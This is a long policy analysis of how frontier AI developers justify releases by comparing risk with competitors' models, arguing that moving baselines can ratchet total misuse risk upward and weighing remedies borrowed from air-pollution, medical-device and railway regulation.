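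People who defend the rewrite also argue that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. The company that paused would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. A leading company is also in a better position to propose a truce than one that has already dropped out of the race. On this view, a safety policy should aim for the greatest reduction in risk for a given commercial cost, because expensive rules with modest benefits will turn companies against safety policies altogether. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

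A critic could reply that if a careful developer adopts safeguards similar to a careless rival's in order to keep up, it is no longer the careful one, and there is less reason to want it in the lead. Anthropic has to answer that it would still do more than its rivals even after relaxing its safeguards. Its promise to keep its existing protections gives that answer some support.

OpenAI's actions in 2026 suggest that limited restraint by one company is commercially possible. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and later held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model until it could meet the company's safety standards. We can't infer from either step whether a company could afford to stop for a year while its rivals continued, the situation Anthropic fears.

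Williams and colleagues suspect a simpler motive that none of the frameworks mentions, which is that safeguards are expensive and slow down releases. They add that stricter safeguards can also benefit a company. One known for safety may attract customers and staff, comply more easily with later laws, and suffer less damage to its reputation after an accident.

### What GovAI made of the new Anthropic policy

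Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and actually pause, falling behind. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would give it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

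Williams and Freund's conclusion depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise to pause. They thought little was lost because they already considered a pause unlikely. Someone who put the chance at 30% would see a larger loss, since even an unreliable promise makes a company more reluctant to do what it promised not to do. Williams and Freund concede part of this. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect.

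They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without publishing the reports and safety goals that Anthropic added in exchange. If other companies copied Anthropic's first policy, as Anthropic says, they could copy this one too.

Williams and Freund think that if the core problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. They also suggest promises that would have burdened it relatively little, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports.

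### Is a small contribution excused because others would cause the harm anyway?

Some critics think a company would be wrong to relax a safeguard even if it is right that doing so would add almost nothing to the total danger.

One critic compares AI developers with a laboratory that handles viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic. Nobody would accept another laboratory's equal carelessness as a reason for it to carry on. Like the two models that might escape control, each laboratory adds almost all of its own risk to the total, so even someone who cared only about marginal risk would close both. The comparison is therefore a good reply to a company that excuses its own risk of accidents or loss of control by pointing to its rivals, but it doesn't answer a company whose model gives attackers only what they already have.

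Philosophers have discussed cases in which one person's contribution seems to make no difference. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. At first, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, yet no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover argued that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice.

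In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers. Each used to turn the dial on one victim's machine a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the dial once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer the same agony, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

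AI developers resemble the bandits and torturers when each adds a little to the total risk, for example by making a weapon slightly easier to build. Under Glover's principle, each company then bears a share of the blame. A company that says an equivalent model is already available is instead claiming that its share is zero. A closer comparison is Parfit's case of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but Parfit thought both acted wrongly because together they killed him.

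A company that relaxes its safeguards only because a competitor has already done so is still partly to blame, just as hardly anyone would acquit a second gunman for saying that he would never have fired if the first hadn't.

A better reply is that relaxing a safeguard can do some good, whereas the gunmen and torturers achieve nothing worthwhile. If the substitution argument holds, removing a filter spares legitimate users from mistaken refusals without making anyone less safe, and the company could spend the money it saves on a protection that works. This reply is strongest when the other model's weights are public, since no agreement could withdraw them.

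Another reply is that people who join a careful AI company usually justify it by saying they think they make a good outcome more likely, not that their marginal contribution to the danger is small. This makes them like someone who joins the torturers to persuade them to stop. Whether that is defensible depends on how well the persuasion works, and on whether the others feel better about pressing their buttons because the newcomer presses one too. Anthropic can point to the frameworks that other companies adopted after its own, though critics can cite the promise it has since dropped.

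Accepted norms, at least in other industries, support the critics. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. But the airline's regulator can also ground the competitor, and AI companies often have no regulator with that kind of power. The comparison therefore supports regulation at least as strongly as it counts against the company. The virus critic accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a reasonable excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it for putting everyone's life at risk.

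The same critic thinks that official policies based on marginal risk harm cooperation. The obvious solution is for everyone to agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and a policy that takes other companies' recklessness as given makes such an agreement harder to imagine. Defenders can reply that parties who distrust each other usually begin to cooperate by making conditional promises. That is fair, and a promise to tighten safeguards if others do gives them a reason to act. But if five companies promise to keep their safeguards only as long as all the others do, one defection can release the rest from their promises.

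Conditional promises can work if each company would prefer to be careful as long as its rivals were. They won't work if some companies would press ahead whatever the others did, and then only a government could impose restraint. Defenders of Anthropic's rewrite believe that at least some rivals would press ahead regardless. Much of their case depends on this belief, but outsiders can't check it because the defenders haven't publicly named the companies.

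A company that relaxes its safeguards may be legally liable for resulting harm even if its own policy allowed the change. As in the asbestos example, some courts hold every contributor liable even when the harm would have happened without any one of them. Williams and colleagues think the case for liability could be particularly strong against a company that recognised a risk, installed safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, and the announcement would be useful evidence for a victim's lawyers. That might discourage OpenAI from using the clause, but it also gives the company a reason to drop that promise when it rewrites the framework.

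## Does each release make the next one easier to justify?

When a developer defends a model by comparing it with the best one already available, the model's release changes the comparison for the next developer. If the new model is slightly more dangerous than any before it, the next developer can compare its own model with this one and release something slightly more dangerous again. The process works like a ratchet, because each release can raise the level of danger used for comparison but not lower it.

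### How small steps add up

Suppose 10% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools available today. Under a company's rule, a new model passes if it raises that success rate by no more than five percentage points over the best model already available. The first model brings the rate to 15% and passes. Attackers can now use it, so it becomes the best available model, and the next one may bring the rate to 20%. If every release uses the whole allowance, the success rate after n releases is

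P₀ + n × e

where P₀ is the rate at the start and e is the tolerance, the largest increase the rule accepts.

| Releases so far | Success rate with the best model | Increase over the previous best | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 20% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 30% | 5 points | 20 points |
| 8 | 50% | 5 points | 40 points |

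After eight releases, half of all beginners succeed, and every developer has truthfully reported an increase of five points. A developer that kept comparing its models with the original 10% success rate would have had to stop at the second release. Alaga and Chen warn about this situation in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

The rule would stop a developer that tried to go from 10% to 30% at once. But the same developer could release versions of its model at 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and pass each time. The rule doesn't require it to wait between releases. A developer could do this without trying to evade the rule, because companies like to ship improvements often, and frequent small updates pass more easily than occasional large ones even when they reach the same level.

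A tolerance set as a proportion of the current success rate grows as that rate rises. Suppose the rate starts at 10% and each model may raise it by a tenth of its current value. The first model may add only one point, and ten releases bring the rate to about 26%. This is slower than adding five points per release, but the eleventh release may add 2.6 points, and the rate passes 50% at the seventeenth.

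The number of developers matters too, because limiting the risk each release adds does not limit the total. If ten developers each raise the total risk by 1% a month, together they raise it by about 10% a month, and it more than triples within a year. One developer acting alone would raise it by less than 13% over the year.

A developer can also raise the baseline without noticing. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of beginners' odds of success. Suppose three developers in turn each release a model that doubles the odds, after running a trial of that size against the best existing model. If each trial has the same 36% chance of detecting the increase, there is a 26% chance (0.64³) that none of them does. By then the odds have risen eightfold, which takes a success rate of 10% to about 47%. The true chance of missing all three increases would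 be somewhat lower, because doublings are easier to detect once more people succeed. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial whenever the margin of error reaches the limit, which would catch many such cases.

Risk can ratchet upward only if the baseline moves and each release is allowed to add some risk. European transport regulators also compare new systems with the existing state of the art, but their principle allows no increase in danger, so trains should not become more dangerous over a long series of approvals. OpenAI's clause on competitors, by contrast, leaves room for small increases in risk.

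### A slow rise and a sudden fall

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparing risk with competitors could weaken safety standards, even if every company made its comparisons perfectly. In a "boiling frog" process, several companies each lower their safeguards by an amount that adds little risk, and nobody notices how much the total risk has grown. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons the usual precautions and others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the industry's standard.

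Their slow process involves weaker safeguards, whereas the table lists releases of better models. The arithmetic is the same, because either change gives an attacker more help.

The sudden process can happen without any model improving. Imagine five companies with equally capable chatbots and good filters that together block 500 would-be fraudsters a month. A sixth company then launches an equally capable chatbot with no filters. Of the 500, 450 move to it and 50 give up. Each of the first five companies can now say that its filters stop only ten fraudsters a month, and all five remove their filters. The 50 who had given up now get help as well.

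If a regulator closes the sixth company's service a year later, all 500 people can carry on as before, because the other companies have removed their filters too. Had those filters stayed in place, the closure would have put the 500 back where they started. The other companies might think they changed little, because most of the harm in this example comes from the sixth company. But the careless company's standard will now last until they reverse their decisions, and each of them may be reluctant to go first.

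Williams and colleagues think intense competition could cause a race to the bottom unless a government can step in. They also find a gradual decline in standards plausible, especially if no regulator is tracking the total risk. They add that the public may react less immediately to a gradual rise in risk, although people might still notice the trend after a visible incident. If the public does react more slowly, a gradual decline is less likely than a sudden collapse to prompt a correction, and it could go further before anybody acts.

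In its framework, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than any competitor it cites, to avoid a race to the bottom. That promise does little to prevent a slow rise in risk, because a company can stay slightly more careful than its rivals for years while its own models, like theirs, give attackers more and more help.

### Who has warned about it?

In some of the strongest language on this question, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote in February 2025 that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to "exponential growth in risk", because investment in AI is growing and companies release more models each year. Whether the growth would be exponential depends on how companies define a small increase. If each release may raise risk by a tenth of its current level, the increases compound, whereas if each may add five percentage points, risk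 grows steadily unless releases become more frequent. A success rate can't grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%, but the number of attempts and the damage from each have no such limit.

Raman and colleagues call it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the last one. The ratchet image fits open models best, because nobody can withdraw them from the baseline. Raman and colleagues also point out that poorly protected models capable of significant harm are already widespread. A developer that compared its model with every available one would therefore start from a baseline that nobody would have chosen.

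The Frontier Model Forum is a more surprising critic, because its members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had some provision for comparing their models with others. It describes "risk creep", in which total risk can grow significantly even though no model crosses a threshold for "net new" risk. A model crosses such a threshold only if it makes possible something that was not possible before, which is roughly Meta's approach. No release in the table above does that, because some beginners could always complete the task and each model adds only a few more. A company with only this kind of threshold could therefore contribute to the entire rise without reaching it.

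The Forum's members have commercial reasons to prefer a moving baseline, so the warning is more credible from them than it would be from an opponent of the industry. But the Forum did not conclude that companies should abandon the approach.

Koessler and colleagues warned that the baseline can rise before anyone releases a new model if companies count the systems they expect from competitors. For example, the best available model might give beginners a 30% success rate, and two companies might each have a model that would bring it to 40%. If the tolerance is five points, neither company may release its model when the comparison is with what is already available. But if each expects the other to release soon, each can argue that its own model will add nothing, and both release.

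*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper with many co-authors from universities and research organisations, warns that absolute risk could increase across the industry without anyone detecting it, and that companies' differing baselines may make this worse while creating a "false sense of safety". For example, three companies might announce results in the same month. One reports that its model adds two points over its own previous model, another reports one point over a competitor's model, and a third reports thirty points over internet search. All three may be accurate, but nobody can add them up or tell from them whether attackers are better off than a year ago.

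The same paper observes that companies usually decide on each type of risk separately and rarely explain how they would combine them. A model that adds a tolerable amount of risk from biological weapons and another tolerable amount from cyberattacks may therefore be approved without anyone having judged the combined risk. The paper lists as an unsolved problem how to measure risk in a way that reflects its accumulation across the industry. It classifies this as a failure of implementation rather than a dispute about the underlying science.

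These critics reason from how the rule works, and they present their warnings as possibilities. None reports a case in which total risk rose measurably because companies accepted a series of small increases. They also draw on each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests.

### How quickly does the baseline catch up?

Most of the best closed models have safeguards, so what an attacker can count on depends largely on open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

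In July 2026, UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that lag was six to ten months. The lag differs by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. All of these estimates put open models months behind, but the lag has narrowed on UK AISI's hacking tasks, while Epoch AI's general figure has, if anything, grown slightly.

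All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on an online forum, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same error affects Epoch AI's index, the gap could be seven or eight months instead of four. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because researchers often run open models through hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions.

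Tests of Kimi K3 also count against the idea that open models have nearly caught up. In the browser test by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The lag shows roughly how long a developer has to wait before it can claim that an equivalent to its model is freely available. It does not show how fast the baseline is rising, because the lag can stay the same whether models improve quickly or slowly.

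To measure how fast open models' scores are rising, researchers need results from the same test at different times. On a test of 41 flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, released about a month earlier, scored 24%. A rule that let a new model score up to ten points above the best open model would have accepted Kimi K3, but a five-point limit would have excluded it. The next developer to use this test can now compare its model with 32% instead of 24%. A few more increases of this size would bring an open model to the level of today's closed ones. However, two scores are far too few to establish a trend, and higher scores on this test don't translate directly into successful attacks.

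### The case for accepting a higher baseline

Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that the baseline really has risen. Once existing models bring beginners to 45%, a model that brings them to 50% adds five points. Comparing it with the original 10% would give an uplift of forty points, but withholding the model would prevent only five. A fixed baseline can also block harmless releases. A new developer's model that brings beginners to 20% would fail the comparison with the original 10%, even though attackers who already have a better model would have little use for it.

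This reply is correct about what a single company can achieve by holding a model back, but it doesn't make a 50% success rate acceptable. The five points matter to a company deciding whether to release its model, but a government deciding whether the situation has become intolerable needs to know about the forty.

A related reply is that refusing to release a model does not lower the baseline. If people have already downloaded weights that raise beginners' success rate to 45%, withholding a new model will not return it to 10%. But it can still delay the next increase. Suppose beginners make 300 attempts a year, and a rival will publish an equivalent model four months after a careful company declines to. Keeping the success rate at 45% instead of 50% for those four months prevents about five successes. The delay is hardly worthwhile if each success is a minor fraud, but well worthwhile if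 each is an epidemic. The reply is also weaker for closed models, because a developer can lower the baseline again by repairing its filters.

The reply with the most practical substance is that defences improve too. If defenders reduce the success rate by d points between one release and the next, the formula becomes

P₀ + n × (e − d)

If each release adds the tolerated five points and defenders remove three, eight releases raise the rate from 10% to 26%, instead of to 50% without the defences. If defenders remove all five points each time, the rate stays at 10% however many models are released. Something like this may happen in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. It could also happen in biology, through measures like the DNA order checks described earlier.

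A developer's comparison can't show whether defences are keeping pace. It compares risk with and without the new model, and both cases include today's defences, so the defences largely cancel out. A developer would get the same five points whether defenders were keeping pace or had fallen far behind. Older industries have a principle for such trade-offs, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls "globally at least equivalent". Under it, a company may accept an increase in risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A developer that relied on improving defences in this way would have to show that the reduction had already happened.

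The lag between closed and open models matters because it gives defenders a head start. Defenders had about five months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, for example. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new types of attack. A shorter lag probably makes d smaller in the formula. If the head start falls from eight months to four, defenders may complete only half as many repairs.

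The delay may also give people time to understand the risks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a model at the frontier may pose unfamiliar ones. On this view, an open model that matches a closed one several months later poses familiar risks. That is reassuring if people have learned from the closed model that the ability does little harm. But the closed model's safeguards may have prevented the harm, in which case a few months without incident are weak evidence of what will happen once anyone can use the ability without restriction.

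The most basic disagreement is over whether accepting one release leads to accepting the next, as the ratchet prediction requires. Developers may instead release better models because they have more computing power, better methods and impatient customers, and mention existing models afterwards as a justification. If so, banning the comparison would change how developers word their announcements but not which models they release.

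Koessler and colleagues borrow a test from law, which asks whether a harm would have occurred without the model. In the table of eight releases, the fourth model brought beginners to 30%. If it had never been released and the later developers would have released theirs anyway, the best model today would still bring beginners to 50%, so the fourth made no lasting difference. But if they released theirs only because the increase looked small, the fifth model would have added ten points to the third model's 25%, which would have failed the rule and stopped the releases there. In that case the fourth developer shares responsibility for everything that followed, although at the time it could correctly report an increase of five points.

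Critics can accept that the cause is uncertain and still reject the rule as a safeguard. Comparisons that never stop a release offer no protection against rising total risk, and even those that stop large jumps allow the same total increase in small steps.

### Has a chain of releases shown the effect?

To document the ratchet, someone would have to find a release that raised the baseline and a later one that a developer accepted because the baseline was higher. They would also need good reason to think that the later model would have failed against the old baseline, and some sign that attackers as a whole had become more capable.

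The release of gpt-oss comes closest to a case of earlier releases making a later one easier to justify, because OpenAI's comparison with other models became more favourable when two stronger Chinese models came out. But OpenAI also judged gpt-oss to be below its "High" threshold, so this is at most one link in a chain of such releases. A second link would be another developer defending its own model by pointing to gpt-oss, and no such case is publicly known.

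The later open models don't fit the theory well. The release of Kimi K3 raised the open baseline for hacking, but there is no sign that anyone approved it on the grounds that the increase was small. We would expect this if competition drives releases and comparisons with existing models play little part.

Documents give better evidence that companies have loosened their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, lists several ways in which Google DeepMind's framework became weaker between February and September 2025. For example, the later version formally allows the company to justify deployment decisions using marginal increases in risk relative to competitors. The evaluation lowers the company's score for how it defines the amount of risk it will tolerate. Anthropic also loosened its rules when it dropped its implied promise to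 pause. Either of the processes that Williams and colleagues describe would produce changes like these early on. However, nobody has shown that attackers gained anything from these policy changes.

Another change at Google DeepMind makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether many small increases have added up to a real rise. The February version said that monitoring after release should draw on evidence such as attempts at misuse and the results of continued testing. The September version replaced this list with a general reference to "post-market monitoring" that doesn't specify what the company will monitor.

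The public record has the same weakness. The published uplift trials used different tasks, models and participants, so nobody can combine their results to see whether beginners do better each year against a fixed baseline. Hacking has a longer series of scores on the same tests, including the steep rise on Cybench, but those scores came from closed models and don't show why developers released those models. If the ratchet were operating, the record would probably look much as it does now, with many modest steps and no measurement of the total. The lack of a documented chain is therefore only weak evidence against the ratchet.

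The clearest confirmation of the theory would be a developer that judged a model too dangerous, held it back, and later released it unchanged because rivals had caught up. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but it cited the need for stronger controls, not competitors' actions. If OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in 2026, with the same safeguards after a competitor had matched it, that would be the first good example.

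## What would keep the baseline from moving?

If each release is allowed to add a little risk and then raises the baseline for the next, total risk keeps growing. A remedy has to fix the baseline, forbid the additions, or at least keep track of them. Other industries have tried all of these approaches. American medical device rules let the baseline drift for decades, French railway rules let it move only towards greater safety, and American air pollution rules set a starting date and cap the total increase. For AI, the remedies are mostly still proposals. Williams and colleagues left them to later briefs in their series.

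### A baseline fixed at a past date

The simplest remedy is for every developer to compare its model with the tools available on the same past date, as OpenAI does in biology with the tools of 2021. If 10% of beginners could complete a dangerous task with those tools, and the limit is 15 percentage points above that, the limit stays at 25% no matter how many new models come out.

The main problem with such a limit is that it can block harmless releases. If attackers can already download a model that brings beginners to 45%, a new company's model that brings them to 40% still fails the test. The rule even shields the company that caused the problem from a slightly safer competitor. A regulator could apply the limit to existing models as well, but nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded.

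A fixed baseline also needs control groups that have not used AI. Volunteers who have never used a chatbot are becoming rare, and those who remain may be older or less interested in technology. If they do worse for those reasons, the model's uplift will look too large. If researchers recruit ordinary people and block AI only during the trial, what participants already learned from using AI will make the uplift look too small. Researchers could instead run one very large control group now and reuse its results for years. This comparison would also become less reliable over time, because volunteers in 2030 will differ from those in 2026 and the task may leak onto the internet, but it may be the best option available.

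For cyberattacks, researchers can use crime statistics instead of volunteers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts global harm from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion.) California's SB 53 treats $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic, but that is 0.2% of the central estimate. Nobody could detect an increase of that size in the total, so the paper models it from changes in the number of attacks and their success. The result scales with the baseline, so if the true figure is $100 billion, the estimated increase shrinks to a fifth.

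A company that sets its own baseline can also change it. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' safety frameworks, records one case in which a developer changed its response to a "high"-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The developer disclosed this in a changelog, but the stricter rule was still gone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from its pause commitments and to adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk. Numerical thresholds would make a later retreat easier to notice, but only a law or contract would make it difficult.

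### Two baselines in one report

A developer could report its results against both a fixed and a current baseline. The new company in the example would report that its model adds 30 points to what people could do without AI and nothing to what they can do today. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly do this, since they must assess absolute risk even when the company also argues from marginal risk. But Anthropic chooses its own tests, and outsiders could track total uplift over time only if every company used the same task and the same fixed baseline.

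Reporting both figures requires a third group of volunteers. At the low success rates of the largest laboratory trial, detecting a doubling takes about 250 people per group, so a third group would raise the total from 500 to 750. Detecting a small difference between a new model and an existing one takes many more. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1,560 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 45% to 50%. Nobody is likely to pay for a trial that large with every release. Most comparisons with a current baseline will therefore find no significant difference, and the useful number will be the largest increase that the trial could not rule out.

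A company can evade the spirit of the rule by putting the smaller figure in the announcement and the larger one in an appendix. It can also treat the report as finished on release day. Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm an open model may do later. Their example is DeepSeek's R1. Its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around its safeguards, and further training by users can also weaken those safeguards.

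Double reporting does not stop any release, but it is the easiest remedy to adopt. It would also create the series of measurements, now missing, that is needed to confirm or refute the ratchet.

### A cap on the total increase

Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has limited how much dirtier clean air may become. In an area that meets the national standards, the baseline is roughly the pollution level when the first large new plant applied for a permit. New sources may together raise pollution above that baseline only by a fixed increment. For fine particles, the annual average may rise by 4 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas and by 1 in large national parks. Each applicant has to count its own emissions together with those of earlier new sources. It must also install the best available pollution controls, and it can't push the total above the national standard even if some of the increment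 is left. When an old plant cuts its emissions, the amount that new sources may add can increase again.

The American experience also shows how small additions can escape a cap. The Environmental Protection Agency let a plant skip the analysis of total pollution if its own contribution was below a "significant impact level". A 2010 rule set this level at an annual average of 0.3 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles in most areas. Fourteen plants that each added 0.29 at the same spot could therefore use up the whole increment without any of them having to analyse the total. A federal appeals court struck down that exemption in 2013, after the agency conceded that the rule left permit authorities too little discretion to demand the full analysis. A cap on AI risk that exempted "negligible" contributions would have the same flaw.

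The help attackers get from several models mostly doesn't add up the way pollution from several chimneys does, as long as attackers rely on the best model. If one model brings beginners to 22%, a second model that also brings them to 22% uses up no more of the allowance. For misuse, a shared cap therefore comes close to a fixed limit on the best available model, with some margin for attackers who combine models. For accidents and loss of control, each new model adds to the total, so an ordinary budget is appropriate.

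Somebody then has to divide the budget. Under American air rules, early applicants can use up the increment before later ones arrive, and a similar rule for AI would reward companies for rushing. An auction would favour the richest companies. The companies can't easily divide the budget among themselves either, because an agreement about who may release what looks much like a cartel. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, leading developers are already asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. An agreement to divide up releases would probably require a much broader exemption.

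Research on risk budgets for AI has started with the easier half of the problem. *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period and limits how much each component may contribute. A company could use this method to stay within its share, but not to decide how large that share should be. The paper also notes that a model's risk can change with its computing resources and the way people use it, so a company could exceed its budget after release without changing the model.

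A regulator can't add up risks that companies don't state clearly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk in terms that outsiders can verify. And while an American state's air rules apply to every plant operating there, a developer abroad can publish weights that Americans download the same day. One such release could exhaust the allowance permanently. The cap would then bar every domestic developer from matching a model that attackers already have, which is the same weakness the fixed baseline has.

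A cap also encourages companies to take on risk up to the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a principle from older industries that counteracts this by requiring companies to reduce risk to "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator between the two must still make any reductions that are reasonably practicable. If regulators applied the same principle to AI, a developer below the cap would still have to install a cheap filter that works.

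### How far back may a comparison reach?

Since 1976, makers of many medical devices in the United States have been able to sell a new product without full proof that it is safe and effective if they show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. This route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, resembles a post-AI baseline because the FDA may have cleared the earlier device by the same kind of comparison.

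Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. It led to DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket, and it went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, when data from a British registry showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. At each step a company had compared its device with an earlier one, but the rules never required anyone to compare the last device with the first or to show that the first was safe.

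The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the route. The institute's committee reported in 2011 that the comparison could not establish safety and effectiveness as long as the earlier devices had never been properly assessed, and it recommended replacing the route. It did not claim that the devices on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA kept the route but has tightened it in places. In 2016 it required the makers of metal-on-metal total hip implants to submit full evidence of safety and effectiveness. In 2018 it said that almost a fifth of clearances relied on a device more than ten years old, and it later let makers of some well-understood devices meet published performance criteria instead of comparing them with an earlier product. Its 2023 draft guidance advised companies to avoid comparisons with devices that have unresolved safety problems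 or design-related recalls.

An age limit copied from medicine would work backwards for AI. Standards for hip implants have improved, so an old implant is a lax reference, but an old AI model is a strict one because it could do less. A rule that the reference model must be less than two years old would push developers towards more dangerous baselines. AI would need a minimum age instead. Suppose the reference must be at least three years old and a new model's success rate may be at most five points higher. The success rate could then rise by at most five points every three years, however many models came out. This would greatly slow the rise of the baseline, but it would also block a release for three years after a rival's model had made it harmless.

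Limiting the number of comparison steps deals with the hip-implant problem directly. If every reference model must have passed a full assessment that didn't rely on comparison, no release can be more than one tolerance above a fully assessed model. If ten developers use the same reference with a five-point tolerance, the drift is at most five points instead of fifty. The European Code of Practice asks for something close to this, with an exception for older models. The rule requires more full assessments, and they have to apply an absolute limit, because an assessor who passes a model for being only slightly worse than the last one is still relying on comparison.

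Companies can also choose a different reference for each claim. Device makers sometimes combined the intended use of one earlier device with the technology of another, until the FDA ruled this out in 2014. An AI developer could similarly compare its model with one existing model on biology and another on hacking. That might be fair if attackers can use both, but a single agent that is good at both could be more dangerous than two separate models.

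The FDA could order every maker of metal-on-metal hips to produce evidence, and joint registries counted the failures. Nobody in the United States can order every AI developer to produce evidence about its models, and attackers don't report their attacks to a registry.

### A rule that allows no increase

On French railways, the GAMAB principle requires a new system to be "at least as good" overall as the existing one, so the baseline can't become less safe. If engineers build a safer signalling system, the next one has to match it. Under a 2013 European regulation on railway risk assessment, a company can use an existing system as a reference only if it has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. That second condition would have stopped many chains of medical devices.

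Zero tolerance for added help could fix the main fault of a fixed baseline, which is that it blocks models that give attackers nothing new. A regulator could keep the limit at 25% and allow a model above it only if the model gives attackers no more help than they already have. If the best available model brings beginners to 45%, a new model at 40% would pass and one at 46% would fail. Models released under this exception couldn't raise the level of help already available.

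In practice, "no more help" depends on the test. The European Code accepts scores within the margin of error of the reference model's. This is sensible for one comparison, but it means that a less precise test allows a larger increase in risk. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the whole range of likely results to be no worse than the reference. Some harmless models would then fail, and their developers would have to run more precise tests.

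The word "overall" causes a different problem, because it lets a decrease in one risk offset an increase in another. A railway may accept slightly more danger at level crossings in return for much less from collisions, since both kill people and accident records give a rate for each. A developer whose model helped less with fraud but more with pathogens would be accepting a small chance of mass death in return for smaller financial losses, with poor estimates of both.

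The knowledge that makes an AI model useful to a biologist can also help an attacker, so a zero-tolerance rule applied to ability alone would stop almost every improvement in the relevant field. Such a rule is workable only if it also takes safeguards into account, because they can make a more capable model safer than a less capable one.

### Comparing models with their safeguards in place

The baseline should reflect what attackers can get. Suppose beginners succeed at a test task 50% of the time with a closed model without its filters, 12% with the filters on, and 30% with the best open model. A developer that publishes the weights of a model that brings them to 40% raises the success rate attackers can reach by ten points. If the developer compares its model with the closed model's unfiltered score, the release appears to add nothing. Testers also have to measure the new model in the form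 attackers could get, with its filters on if the company sells access and after hostile retraining if it publishes the weights.

Under this rule, a developer can improve its model without raising the baseline, as long as its safeguards improve too. The baseline can fall when a developer repairs its filters, but not below the level set by the best open model.

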